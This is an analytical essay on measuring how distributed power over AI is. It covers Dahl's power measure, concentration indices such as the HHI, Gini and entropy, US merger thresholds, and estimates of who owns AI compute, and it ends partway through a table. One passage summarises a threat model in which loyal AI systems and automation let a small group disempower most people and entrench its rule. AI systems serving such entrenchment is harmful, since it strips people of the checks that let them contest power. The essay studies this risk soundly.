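# Measuring whether power over AI stays distributed: concentration indices, accountability and response to shocks

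## What it means for power over AI to be distributed

Power over artificial intelligence (AI) counts as distributed when many separate actors control what goes into AI systems and what those systems can do, and when the most powerful actors are accountable to someone else. Economists study how much each actor controls, mostly by measuring market shares. Lawyers and political scientists study which courts, regulators or auditors can constrain those actors. Other researchers track how the distribution of power changes over time, as firms overtake one another or a supply line fails.

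The evidence on whether power over AI is distributed is mixed. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, describes falling prices for AI models and frequent changes in which model leads, but heavy concentration in the chips and cloud services the models run on. Whether this counts as distributed power depends on the definition of power and the part of the industry being considered.

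### The layers of AI production

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, divides the supply chain behind AI products into five layers. The first is the specialised processors and memory chips that do the calculations. The second is the data centres and cloud services that house the chips and rent out their capacity. The third is training data and the tools for handling it. The fourth is foundation models, which are large models trained on that data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The fifth is applications such as chatbots and coding assistants. "Upstream" means nearer the raw inputs, and "downstream" means nearer the final user.

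Using five layers is a choice, and it affects which companies are counted. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) uses a list that runs from raw materials and energy to networks and end-user devices, so it includes makers of gas turbines and telecoms equipment as well as designers of AI chips. In the five-layer scheme, a turbine maker has no share of any layer, however much data centres depend on its turbines.

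Many firms also work in several layers. According to Frost and colleagues, the large listed American AI companies operated in an average of two of the five layers in the early 2000s; more recently they have operated in three to four, and some in all five. Others, such as the chipmaker TSMC and the equipment maker ASML, have stayed specialised. Measuring a firm's share of each layer separately misses what it gains from combining them. For example, a cloud company that trains its own models sells computing capacity to the same developers it competes with. The OECD warns that such integrated firms can favour their own products, bundle them and make it harder for users to leave.

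The argument about distribution is mostly about compute, data and capabilities, which run through these layers. Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI. Data means the text, images and records from which models learn. Capabilities are what the finished models can do. A chip can be in only one data centre at a time, so shares of compute add up to 100 per cent. Data and models can be copied, so one actor can gain them without another losing them, as happens when a developer releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A customer can also use capabilities without owning them by renting access to a frontier model (one at or near the best capability of its time), but only until the owner withdraws access.

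### Power as a relation

Political scientists have long objected to treating whoever has the most resources as the most powerful actor, which in AI would often mean whoever has the most chips. Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) gave the definition from which much later work starts, that A has power over B insofar as A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". By this definition, a police officer who diverts traffic from its usual course has power over the drivers, but a bystander who orders them to keep to the right when they already do so has none.

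Dahl put this into numbers. Let p₁ be the probability that B does the thing when A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it when A does not act. The amount of A's power is then

M = p₁ − p₂.

Suppose a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the professor politely asks and the chance stays the same, M is 0. If the professor threatens to fail the student and the chance rises to 99 in 100, M is 0.98. M reaches its maximum of 1 when A always gets B to do something B would never have done otherwise.

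Dahl called the professor's right to fail the student the base of the professor's power. He described the base as "inert, passive", meaning that an actor has to use it somehow before anyone's behaviour changes. We can therefore compare two actors' power by comparing what they hold only to the extent that a difference in holdings lets us infer a difference in how others respond. Most published figures on AI, such as shares of chips, data centres or training data, describe bases of power.

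Dahl also doubted that power could be measured on a single scale. A professor can almost always get ten students to take a Friday examination, while the local police can keep about half the student drivers from overstaying their parking limit. Dahl thought it was impossible to say which of them has more power, because he saw no valid way to combine the kind of behaviour affected, the number of people affected and the size of the change. Any single overall score for power over AI has the same problem.

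Peter Morriss put the objection to counting resources more strongly, calling the reduction of power to resources the "vehicle fallacy". Keith Dowding answers that whether it is a fallacy depends on how one measures the resources. This leaves some room for indices of holdings, provided their makers choose the measure carefully.

Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, set out the conditions under which a resource gives its holder power over someone. In their example, an armed sentry orders a man in uniform to halt, and he halts. If he stopped because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the gun made no difference and the sentry exercised no power. On their account, a threat works only if the person threatened understands what the other side wants, regards the sanction as a real loss, minds that loss more than the cost of complying, and believes the other side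 would carry out the threat.

An actor that holds a resource may not be able to use it against a particular person or firm, and even if it can, somebody may be able to stop the actor from doing so.

Dahl's critics thought he had looked for power in too few places. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, added control of the agenda, which lets the powerful keep a grievance from coming up for decision. Steven Lukes (2012) describes a further form, in which the powerful shape what other people want so that no conflict arises. David Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, replies that Dahl's 1957 definition already covers both cases, and reports that Lukes has since agreed but finds the definition too broad to guide research. On Baldwin's reading, the dispute was mainly about how to observe power. That is still a practical problem for AI, because market shares don't measure a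 company's influence over which rules a legislature considers, or a chatbot's influence over what its users believe.

### Three worlds with equal shares

A firm can have considerable power over a customer even when market shares are equal. In an imaginary case, four cloud firms each hold 25 per cent of the compute available for rent. A small software company runs its product on one of them, and that cloud firm threatens to cut the company off unless it drops a service that competes with the cloud firm's own.

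In the first world, the company can move to another supplier within a day at little cost, so it ignores the threat. In the second world, it gives in because it cannot move. Its code works only with one provider's tools, taking its data elsewhere would incur a large fee, and rebuilding would take a year, which is longer than it can wait. The third world has the same obstacles to switching, but a regulator can order the cloud firm to keep supplying the company, and acts fast when asked. The company refuses to give in, fairly confident that the service will continue.

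With invented probabilities, Dahl's measure gives the following.

| World | Share of each cloud firm | Chance the company drops the service if threatened | Chance if not threatened | Power (M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can switch | 25% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Customers cannot switch | 25% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| A regulator can compel supply | 25% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Any index computed from the shares alone has the same value in every row. The conditions that Bachrach and Baratz listed explain the differences. Losing the supplier does little harm where switching is easy. Where a regulator is ready to step in, the company has good reason to think that the threat won't be carried out. All the conditions hold only in the second world.

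The obstacles in the second world exist in real markets. In *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, Gambacorta and Shreeti list cloud providers' fees for moving data out, restrictions in proprietary software, and the bundling of cloud services with other products. They also point to CUDA, the industry-standard programming platform that comes with Nvidia's processors, so leaving Nvidia usually means giving up tools and habits as well as hardware.

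The low figure for the third world understates its risks. The regulator now has power over the cloud firms, so someone has to oversee the regulator. The protection it offers also depends on its record. If its orders take eighteen months, or if it has never issued one, the small company may not dare to rely on it, and the figure rises from 0.10 back towards 0.85.

### Three questions for an indicator

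Shares still matter in this example, because the company would probably have had more alternatives with forty cloud firms instead of four. Concentration indices measure how shares are divided, so they are a sensible place to start.

The contrast between the second and third worlds also raises the question of who can check the holders of power, which measures of accountability address. An actor is accountable when it must explain its conduct to a body that can question it and impose consequences. An actor's size does not determine whether it is accountable.

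A shock can also concentrate power suddenly. Suppose that in the first world, where switching is easy, a fire or an export ban shuts down one of the four firms and removes a quarter of the supply. If the other three are already running close to full capacity, the displaced customers cannot find another supplier, and the remaining firms can set terms that nobody would have accepted the day before. Measurements taken before the shock would have given little warning. The OECD has a related concern about present conditions, which is that rising energy costs, supply-chain disruptions and tighter financing may strengthen the few integrated firms that own their infrastructure, because smaller rivals are less able to absorb these pressures.

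A precise indicator for one of these questions can mislead when used to answer another. A measure can be reliable, meaning that repeating it gives the same result, without being valid, meaning that it captures what we want to know. The OECD counts 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, which is good evidence that new firms can enter. It is poor evidence that power over AI has spread fivefold, because many of those developers may rely on the same chips and cloud providers, and the count gives a tiny newcomer the same weight as the market leader.

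Long before AI, researchers disagreed about how widely power was distributed in American cities. Bachrach and Baratz observed in 1962 that researchers trained in sociology regularly found that a few people ran the towns they studied, while those trained in political science just as regularly found that power was widely spread. The findings matched the researchers' discipline even though the towns varied. Dahl studied who succeeded in getting proposals adopted in New Haven in urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. He found that different people had the most influence in each area and concluded that no single elite governed. A researcher who had asked which proposals never came up might have reached a different conclusion.

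Records of compliance can also be misleading evidence of power. A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass may see every bill pass, but that doesn't show that the president has power over Congress. Similarly, a cloud firm whose customers accept all its terms may dominate them, or it may have learned which terms they will accept and offer only those.

### How much distribution is desirable

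People who agree on all of this can still disagree about the goal. One group fears concentration because it can lead to domination. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe the case they consider worst, which has three necessary parts. One actor or a small group gains economic, political, military or ideological power through AI, uses it to "severely disempower a majority of people", and entrenches the resulting order until others can no longer contest or undo it.

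Much of the argument depends on the last part. Rulers have needed generals and officials, company heads have needed boards and senior staff, and all of these people could refuse or rebel. Workers, soldiers and consumers have had leverage because others needed them. Stead and Hobbs argue that loyal AI systems and widespread automation could remove these checks. They also use a wider definition of power than Dahl's, borrowed from Max Weber: the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, despite resistance if necessary. The difference matters because an actor with enough automated labour might get its way without changing what anyone else does. Shares of chips and cloud capacity are relevant to how such an actor might acquire power, but they are little help in judging whether anyone could later take it away.

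Others fear the opposite, that dangerous capabilities will spread to more people than any government can supervise. If only five companies can build a model that could help someone design a pathogen, inspectors have only five companies to check. But once such a model's parameters are posted for public download, nobody can recall them. Rivalry is another worry, because closely matched developers may cut corners on safety to stay ahead.

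Experts take both dangers seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists about 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. Assuming no new safeguards before 2030, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 18.0 per cent for power centralisation, 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities, and 21.0 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. These figures are averages of personal judgements with wide, overlapping margins, so their order means little.

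The same experts gave governments and developers of general-purpose models most of the responsibility for reducing the risks. Saeri and colleagues reason that safeguards in the model can reduce many risks at once, whereas users and the companies that deploy models would often act too late. That reasoning is easier to apply when there are few developers, but Saeri and colleagues do not recommend keeping the number small. They also count power centralisation among the risks that stay high even after sensible precautions.

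No indicator can settle this dispute. If the number of companies with a frontier model rose from five to twenty, a concentration index could record the change accurately, but people would see it as good news or as a warning depending on what they fear. Some people also want different degrees of distribution in different layers. They might want applications and ordinary models in as many hands as possible, but the most dangerous capabilities in a few hands under close inspection.

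## How concentration indices work and what they leave out

A concentration index reduces a list of shares to one number, which lets people compare markets or follow one market over time. Each index discards a different part of the list, so one can rise while another falls when the same market changes.

### Four ways to summarise a list of shares

Suppose four companies hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the compute for rent in some region.

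The concentration ratio is the combined share of the largest few holders, usually three, four or five. Here the three-company ratio is 40 + 30 + 20 = 90 per cent. It requires data only on the leaders, but does not show how their total is divided among them. If the shares were 70, 10, 10 and 10, the ratio would still be 90 per cent.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) uses every share. To compute it, square each percentage share and add the squares:

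HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

For the four companies this gives 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The index reaches its maximum of 10,000 when one company holds the whole market, and it is close to 0 when thousands of companies each hold a tiny share. Some authors write shares as fractions, so their scale runs from 0 to 1 and the same market has an HHI of 0.30. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. The biggest company here has four times the share of the smallest and adds sixteen times as much to the index.

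The HHI is easier to interpret when converted to an effective number, which is the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same HHI. If n companies have equal shares, each holds 100/n per cent, so the HHI is n × (100/n)² = 10,000/n. The effective number is therefore 10,000 divided by the HHI. In this market, it is 10,000/3,000, or about 3.3.

The Gini coefficient is a measure of inequality, best known from studies of income. It compares every holder with every other:

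G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is what actor i holds, n is the number of actors and x̄ is their average holding. The six pairs of companies differ by 10, 20, 30, 10, 20 and 10 points, or 100 in total. The double sum includes each pair twice, which makes 200, and dividing by 2 × 16 × 25 = 800 gives 0.25.

Adding 96 companies that would like to rent out compute but have none to the list leaves the HHI at 3,000, because the square of zero is zero. The Gini coefficient rises to 0.97, because 96 of the 100 companies now have nothing. A researcher therefore has to decide who belongs on the list, including actors with no share, before computing a Gini coefficient.

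| Shares (per cent) | Top three | HHI | Effective number | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 90% | 3,000 | 3.3 | 0.25 |
| The same, plus 96 companies with nothing | 90% | 3,000 | 3.3 | 0.97 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 90% | 5,200 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 40, 30, 30 | 100% | 3,400 | 2.9 | 0.07 |
| 50, 50 | 100% | 5,000 | 2.0 | 0 |

The fourth row shows the original market after the two smallest companies merge. The HHI rises because there are fewer suppliers, but the Gini coefficient falls from 0.25 to 0.07 because the three remaining companies have more equal market shares. An equal duopoly has a Gini coefficient of 0, and so does a monopoly if the monopolist is the only company on the list.

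The choice of index should depend on the question. The concentration ratio shows how much the leaders would control if they acted together. The HHI and the effective number are better for showing how few holders share the total. The Gini coefficient is useful for questions about inequality within a known population, such as whether most countries have any AI data centres.

Even the HHI leaves out information. Two industries can have the same HHI and different numbers of firms, as the encyclopaedia article *Industrial Concentration* points out. A company with 55 per cent of a market and several hundred tiny rivals would have an HHI of just over 3,000, almost the same as the four companies above, but its customers might be in a very different position. Finkelstein and Friedberg, in *Reply to Professor Stigler*, objected that the index hardly responds to small firms, which they thought made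 it a poor measure of trends. If ten newcomers with 1 per cent each replaced the company with 10 per cent, the HHI would fall only from 3,000 to 2,910. They preferred a measure based on entropy, which multiplies each share by its logarithm instead of squaring it. In the same case, the effective number based on entropy rises from 3.6 to 4.5, while the one based on the HHI rises only from 3.3 to 3.4. Entropy would give an earlier sign of change if the worry is that AI has no room for newcomers.

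In practice, the Gini coefficient can be very high where the HHI is low. Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays participants in its own tokens for running AI models and for rating the output of others. Participants lock up tokens as a stake, and a larger stake gives them more say over the ratings. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed almost two years of records from its 64 subnets, each a separate marketplace for one kind of AI work. The Gini coefficient of stakes averaged 0.98, close to the maximum. The HHI averaged 0.14, or about 1,400 on the scale to 10,000, which is below their 0.15 limit for an unconcentrated market.

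Stakes in Bittensor confer votes, so Lui and Sun could also measure control directly, by finding the smallest group of wallets that held 51 per cent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of the wallets were enough. The high Gini coefficient was the better warning here, although it was partly due to the many wallets that held almost nothing. One person can also own several wallets, in which case even counting the wallets needed for a majority understates the concentration. Most of the AI industry has no such voting rule, so researchers can't work out how large a share confers control there.

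### From foreign trade to merger control

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the square root of the index in 1945, in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*. Orris Herfindahl used the sum of squares in a 1950 dissertation on the steel industry, and for years economists credited the index to him alone. An economist who had written a 1955 paper on measures of concentration later took the blame for this, in remarks that appear in Conversable Economist's *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020). Hirschman set out the history in 1964 and found that several recent papers called it a "Gini index". M. A. Adelman added the effective number in 1969.

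Hirschman argued in his book that a large state could gain political power over smaller countries by drawing them into trade and then exploiting their dependence. His index measured how far a country's trade was concentrated on a few partners, but not whether a partner could use that concentration politically.

The HHI is best known from American merger control. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines that the department wrote with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. If a merger leaves the HHI above that level and raises it by more than 100 points, the agencies presume that it harms competition, and the companies have to produce evidence to rebut this. The agencies presume the same if the merged company has more than 30 per cent of the market and the HHI rises by more than 100 points. A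 merger of companies with shares a and b raises the index by (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab. When the companies with 20 and 10 per cent merged in the table above, the HHI rose by 400, four times the 100-point threshold.

The threshold for a highly concentrated market has changed twice. The agencies set it at 1,800 in 1982, between the HHI of a market of five equal companies (2,000) and that of a market of six (1,667). In 2010 they raised it to 2,500, the level of four equal companies, and required an increase of more than 200 points (Congressional Research Service, 2024). In 2023 they restored the 1,800 threshold and the earlier required increase of more than 100 points. A market with a steady HHI of 2,000 would therefore have been highly concentrated in 2009, moderately concentrated in 2011 and highly concentrated again in 2024.

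The US Department of Justice attributes the return to "experience and evidence developed since" 2010 but does not set out that evidence. *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair appointed by President Trump, kept the guidelines after the change of government because he thought that guidelines work best with some stability and that rewriting them is slow and expensive. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of 2026, still treats them as current.

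Officials use an HHI threshold of 1,800 to pick out mergers that deserve a closer look. A company that grows to 90 per cent of a market without acquisitions breaks no rule about the HHI, and a market can lawfully stay above 1,800 for decades. Reports on AI often compare an HHI with this threshold, which can make the number seem more authoritative than it is. The threshold was not chosen to mark the point at which a supplier becomes able to influence a legislature or dictate terms to a ministry.

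### Holders that nobody reports

Published figures often name the largest holders and put the rest under "others". Suppose a market report gives 40 per cent for one company, 30 for another and 30 for all others combined. The HHI depends on how many companies are in the last group, which the report does not state.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration from minerals to finished models, Akimitsu (2026) squares only the named shares. The unnamed companies count towards the total used to calculate the shares but add nothing to the sum of squares, as if they were infinitely many and infinitely small. For the market above, this gives 1,600 + 900 = 2,500. If the unnamed companies were a single company, the HHI would be 3,400, so the true value lies between the two. In the market of 40, 30, 20 and 10, the HHI is 3,000.

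The method therefore gives a lower bound, which is close to the true value when the unnamed group's share is small. Akimitsu's figure of 8,100 for advanced chip packaging is the square of the leading company's 90 per cent, and the remaining 10 per cent could add at most 100 points, however it is divided. The bound is much looser when the unnamed group is large. The Gini coefficient has no comparable fix, because computing it requires the number of small holders as well as their combined share.

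### The model layer by developer, by usage and by country

A concentration index usually depends more on what it counts than on how it treats small holders. Akimitsu gives three HHIs for AI models. Two of them, about 490 and about 1,150, fall within the range that US agencies regard as unproblematic, the first well within it. The third, about 5,539, indicates more concentration than an equal duopoly.

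The figure of 490 comes from a list of models kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the development of AI. Each developer's share is its fraction of the frontier models released in 2025. The effective number of developers is about 20. "Frontier" is used broadly here, since the list includes 164 models for that year. Each release also has the same weight, so a model with a hundred million users counts as much as one that hardly anybody runs.

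The figure of 1,150 (1,149 before rounding) is based on usage of OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models from one account. Each company's share is the part of OpenRouter's total activity, as it stood on 20 July 2026, that went to its models. The largest company had 19 per cent and no other reached 16. The effective number of companies is about 9.

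Akimitsu labels the OpenRouter figure a proxy. OpenRouter is only one route to these models, and its data exclude use through a chatbot's own app or an employer's direct contract with the developer. The largest chatbots may therefore have a far bigger share of all use than of OpenRouter's traffic. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual in a way that affects any conclusion about power, because a routing service appeals to people who want to switch easily between models, and a single supplier has the least hold over them.

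The figure of 5,539 is also based on the number of models released, but it counts all developers in one country as a single actor. The effective number is 1.8. Akimitsu calls the figure provisional because it covers only the 23 models released up to July 2026. With so few models, one release can noticeably change the index. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would produce an HHI of 5,539, and moving one model from the first country to the second would lower it to about 5,200.

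The three figures also refer to different dates. We can isolate the effect of the unit by keeping the data and the date fixed and treating each country as one actor. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models on the list and American organisations released 68. On OpenRouter in July 2026, about 66 per cent of activity went to models from Chinese developers and 33 per cent to models from American ones. Summing the squares of the country shares in each dataset gives two more figures for the table.

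| Total | Who counts as one actor | Date | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released | Developer | 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Frontier models released | Country | 2025 | about 4,040 | 2.5 |
| Frontier models released | Country | January to July 2026 | 5,539 | 1.8 |
| Activity on OpenRouter | Company | 20 July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Activity on OpenRouter | Country | July 2026 | about 5,445 | 1.8 |

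Grouping by country makes the index for releases about eight times as high and the index for usage almost five times as high, without any change in who made or used what. Akimitsu reports that the country index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. More than half of that rise came after 2025 and depends on the 23 models counted for 2026, a partial year, so the trend is less certain than it appears.

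The right unit for a concentration index depends on which actors can act together. Two American developers that compete for the same customers act separately when one raises its prices, but they are closer to a single actor if their government forbids both to serve a foreign country. The country index is therefore a reasonable guide to what governments could do with the developers under their jurisdiction, as long as those governments are able and willing to direct them. It is a poor guide to how much choice customers normally have.

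### Why economists distrust the step from concentration to market power

For much of the twentieth century, many economists assumed that an industry's structure shaped how its companies behaved, and that their behaviour determined prices and profits. On this view, a high HHI was itself evidence of market power, the ability to keep prices above costs. One early doubter, John Perry Miller of Yale, wondered in *Measures of Monopoly Power and Concentration* whether the belief that one number could sum up an industry's competitiveness was a sign that economics was immature.

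The assumption does hold in one textbook model. In the Cournot model, companies sell identical products, and each decides how much to produce while taking the output of the others as given. The average profit margin, weighted by market share, is then

average margin = HHI / (10,000 × ε),

where ε is the price elasticity of demand, meaning the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. With an HHI of 3,000 and an elasticity of 1.5, the average margin is 20 per cent of the price.

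In the same model, the HHI can rise even as customers become better off. Suppose two companies each have costs of 40 per unit, and the market price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. Each sells 20 units, the price is 60 and the HHI is 5,000. One company then cuts its costs to 10 per unit. It expands to 40 units, its rival shrinks to 10, and the price falls to 50. The HHI has risen to 6,800, yet customers are paying less and buying more. The formula still holds, because the efficient company now earns a large margin, but a regulator who treated the rise in the HHI as a sign of harm to customers would be mistaken.

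In 2019 Carl Shapiro argued, in Akimitsu's summary, that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, so finding out why it rose requires studying each market separately. Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton warned in the same year against returning to the old practice of inferring market power from concentration. Measuring market power directly is also difficult. Jan De Loecker and colleagues estimated that the average markup of American firms over marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, rose from 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent. Chad Syverson cautioned that markup estimates based on company accounts rest on strong assumptions, and that conclusions depend heavily on how market power is defined.

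Shapiro also objected that many of the markets in these statistics aren't markets in any useful sense. A national figure for an industry may combine firms that never compete for the same customer. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter found that between 1990 and 2014 concentration in American product markets rose nationally but fell locally.

National concentration can rise while local concentration falls. If a hundred towns of equal size each have a single, separately owned shop, the national HHI is 100 and the HHI in each town is 10,000. If a chain then opens a branch in every town and takes half of the sales, the national HHI rises to about 2,525 and the HHI in each town falls to 5,000. Shoppers have more choice, even though national retail has become far more concentrated.

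How the product is defined matters as much as the geography. Gustavo Grullon and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of American industries had become more concentrated since the late 1990s. Lanier Benkard, Ali Yurukoglu and Anthony Lee Zhang used narrow product markets, like those considered in antitrust cases, and found that the median HHI fell between 1994 and 2019.

Even within an agreed market boundary, the HHI treats all products as identical. This is a strong assumption for AI models, because a small free model may hardly compete with an expensive one that can do long programming tasks. Bailey and Raisanen, in *A General Concentration Index for Multiproduct Firms with Differentiated Products*, propose an index that weights products by how well they substitute for one another and equals the HHI when the products are identical. This index makes the exact boundary less important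 but needs substitution data, which are much harder to obtain than market shares.

### Steps without substitutes

Akimitsu accepts that badly defined markets produce misleading figures, but argues that this problem doesn't arise for the upstream parts of AI production. An HHI is informative when the market's boundary lies where substitution becomes hard. Producers cannot substitute anything else for packaging chips, printing their circuits or refining gallium, so on this argument a high HHI for any one of these steps indicates a real bottleneck.

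The paper's evidence supports this argument for some materials and undermines it for others. Cobalt refining has an HHI of 6,241, yet batteries with cobalt-free cathodes grew from about 10 per cent of the electric-vehicle market in 2020 to more than 55 per cent in 2025. The evidence supports the argument much better for rare-earth magnets, because the main alternative has only about a tenth of the magnetic strength. A researcher has to establish the lack of substitutes separately for each step, because the HHI does not measure it.

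Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration rises steeply from models and cloud services up to chips and minerals, but the layers are not measured in the same way. Akimitsu defines the cloud market broadly and calls the result cautious, because a narrower definition would give a higher HHI. That is true of the cloud figure alone, but using broad markets at one end and narrow ones at the other would by itself produce part of the rise. The unit also changes between layers, from companies to countries. When we count models by country too, their HHI is already above 5,000 on the 2026 figures, not far below that of cobalt refining. The order of the layers may well stay the same, since only one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, but concentration rises less steeply than the headline figures suggest.

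Even when the market boundary is well drawn, a company may be the only supplier of some step because nobody else does it as well. Akimitsu concedes that a high share does not necessarily let a company raise prices if competitors can enter easily or its buyers are powerful.

That concession matters more for prices than for power in Dahl's sense. In the two-company example, the efficient company's customers pay less than they used to. But if it refuses to serve a customer, that customer has to turn to a rival that now sells 10 units instead of 20. The harm depends on how quickly the rival could expand, which market shares don't measure.

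## Compute: who makes it, who owns it and who uses it

Three groups of companies have some control over the world's AI compute. One group makes the hardware, another owns the finished chips, and a third uses them to train and run models. Many companies belong to only one of these groups, so an HHI for compute depends heavily on which group it covers.

### The makers

Akimitsu gives an HHI for several steps in making and supplying compute. High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and advanced packaging joins the two into a working unit. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest circuits. Gallium is a metal that some chips need in tiny amounts.

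| Step | Leading share | HHI | Source of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 | Synergy Research Group |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 | TrendForce |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | TrendForce |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | US Geological Survey |
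| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | Research on the chip industry |

The paper is a single-author preprint, and most of these shares come from market-research firms. Akimitsu sorts the evidence into four grades. "Measured" figures, such as the gallium shares, come from official counts. "Derived" figures are those Akimitsu computed from measured ones. "Modelled" figures, such as an industry body's shares of cobalt refining, rest on estimates with stated assumptions. "Proxy" figures, the lowest grade, stand in for something else.

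The cloud figure uses revenue from cloud services as a proxy for installed computing capacity. This leaves out Meta, which is one of the largest owners of AI chips but, as Epoch AI points out, has no cloud business.

Some of the arithmetic is easy to check. Memory shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent give 4,174, which fits Akimitsu's description of three suppliers, the largest with about 57 per cent. Gallium shares of 99.0, 0.7 and 0.3 per cent give 9,802, and rounding explains the difference from 9,804. These checks support the sums but do not test whether the market researchers got the shares right.

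Akimitsu's share for AI accelerators, the processors themselves, is harder to reconcile with other evidence. The paper cites analysts' estimates that one firm supplies about 86 per cent of them, but gives no HHI for this step. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's own processors, called TPUs, had the computing power of almost 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, about a fifth of the world total. Even the low end of the range for TPUs, 3.1 million, leaves less than 85 per cent for all other designers combined.

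The two sources may differ partly because analysts count chips sold to customers, and Google has mostly kept its TPUs for its own data centres. The sources also cover different periods. The choice of source affects the HHI, since a share of 86 per cent contributes 7,396 points by itself, while a market split 80 to 20 has a total HHI of 6,800.

Akimitsu also compares countries' shares of minerals at different stages of production. Graphite has an HHI of 1,833 for reserves, 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for processing. China has 32 per cent of the reserves but does 93 per cent of the processing. Concentration also rises from reserves to processing for copper, cobalt and rare earths, although cobalt reserves are already fairly concentrated, with half in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

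Gallium has no deposits of its own, so refiners recover it from other ores, mainly bauxite, the ore of aluminium. According to an assessment that Akimitsu cites, existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium production. Gallium's near-maximum HHI therefore reflects who has built recovery plants. Other countries could build them too, though Akimitsu expects such changes to take years.

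### The owners

Five companies own most of the finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100s.

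Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from their spending. It first estimates how many chips Nvidia sold, using Nvidia's revenue and average prices. Nvidia has said that a few very large customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how that half is divided. Their figures for 2024 imply that Microsoft accounted for about 21 per cent of the total, Meta for 11 per cent, and Amazon and Google for 8 per cent each.

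Epoch AI's researchers used Meta's total investment to check their estimate of how much of Nvidia's data-centre output Meta bought. If Meta had still bought only 11 per cent in 2025, those purchases would have become a smaller part of its total investment while AI was driving that investment up. The researchers thought this unlikely and raised their estimate to about 13 per cent.

They also correct for discounts. If the largest customers make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, each dollar buys them

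(1 − hd) / (1 − d)

times as many chips as the average price implies. With half of the market and a 10 per cent discount, the factor is 1.06.

Other chips need different methods. The researchers credit all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. For CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, they estimate how many chips its data centres could power from their electrical capacity. They run the whole calculation many times with different plausible inputs to get a central estimate and a range.

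The shares are sensitive to errors in the total. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected a mistake that had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, in Oracle's own total and in the "Other" category. The correction removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of the world total. If the five companies hold 71 per cent of the corrected 20 million, the same chips would be less than 68 per cent of the uncorrected 21 million. An earlier Epoch AI headline did put their share at about two-thirds.

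The estimates for individual owners are detailed enough to compute an approximate HHI. At the end of 2025, Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents out of roughly 20 million. Microsoft had nearly 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta about 2.3 million and Oracle just over 1 million. CoreWeave had about 850,000, and xAI, an AI developer that has since merged with SpaceX, had about 550,000. Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent. Squaring these shares and adding them up gives an HHI of about 1,300, equivalent to between seven and eight equal owners. The remaining 16 per cent or so would add little to the index if it is spread over dozens of smaller companies.

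That calculation treats all Chinese companies as one owner. Splitting their 5 per cent equally among ten companies lowers the HHI by only about 20 points. But the 5 per cent leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates separately that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia hardware into China in 2024 and 2025, in breach of American export controls. Adding the top of that range would raise the Chinese companies' share to about 13 per cent.

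| Treatment of Chinese owners | Official purchases only | With 1.6 million smuggled |
|---|---|---|
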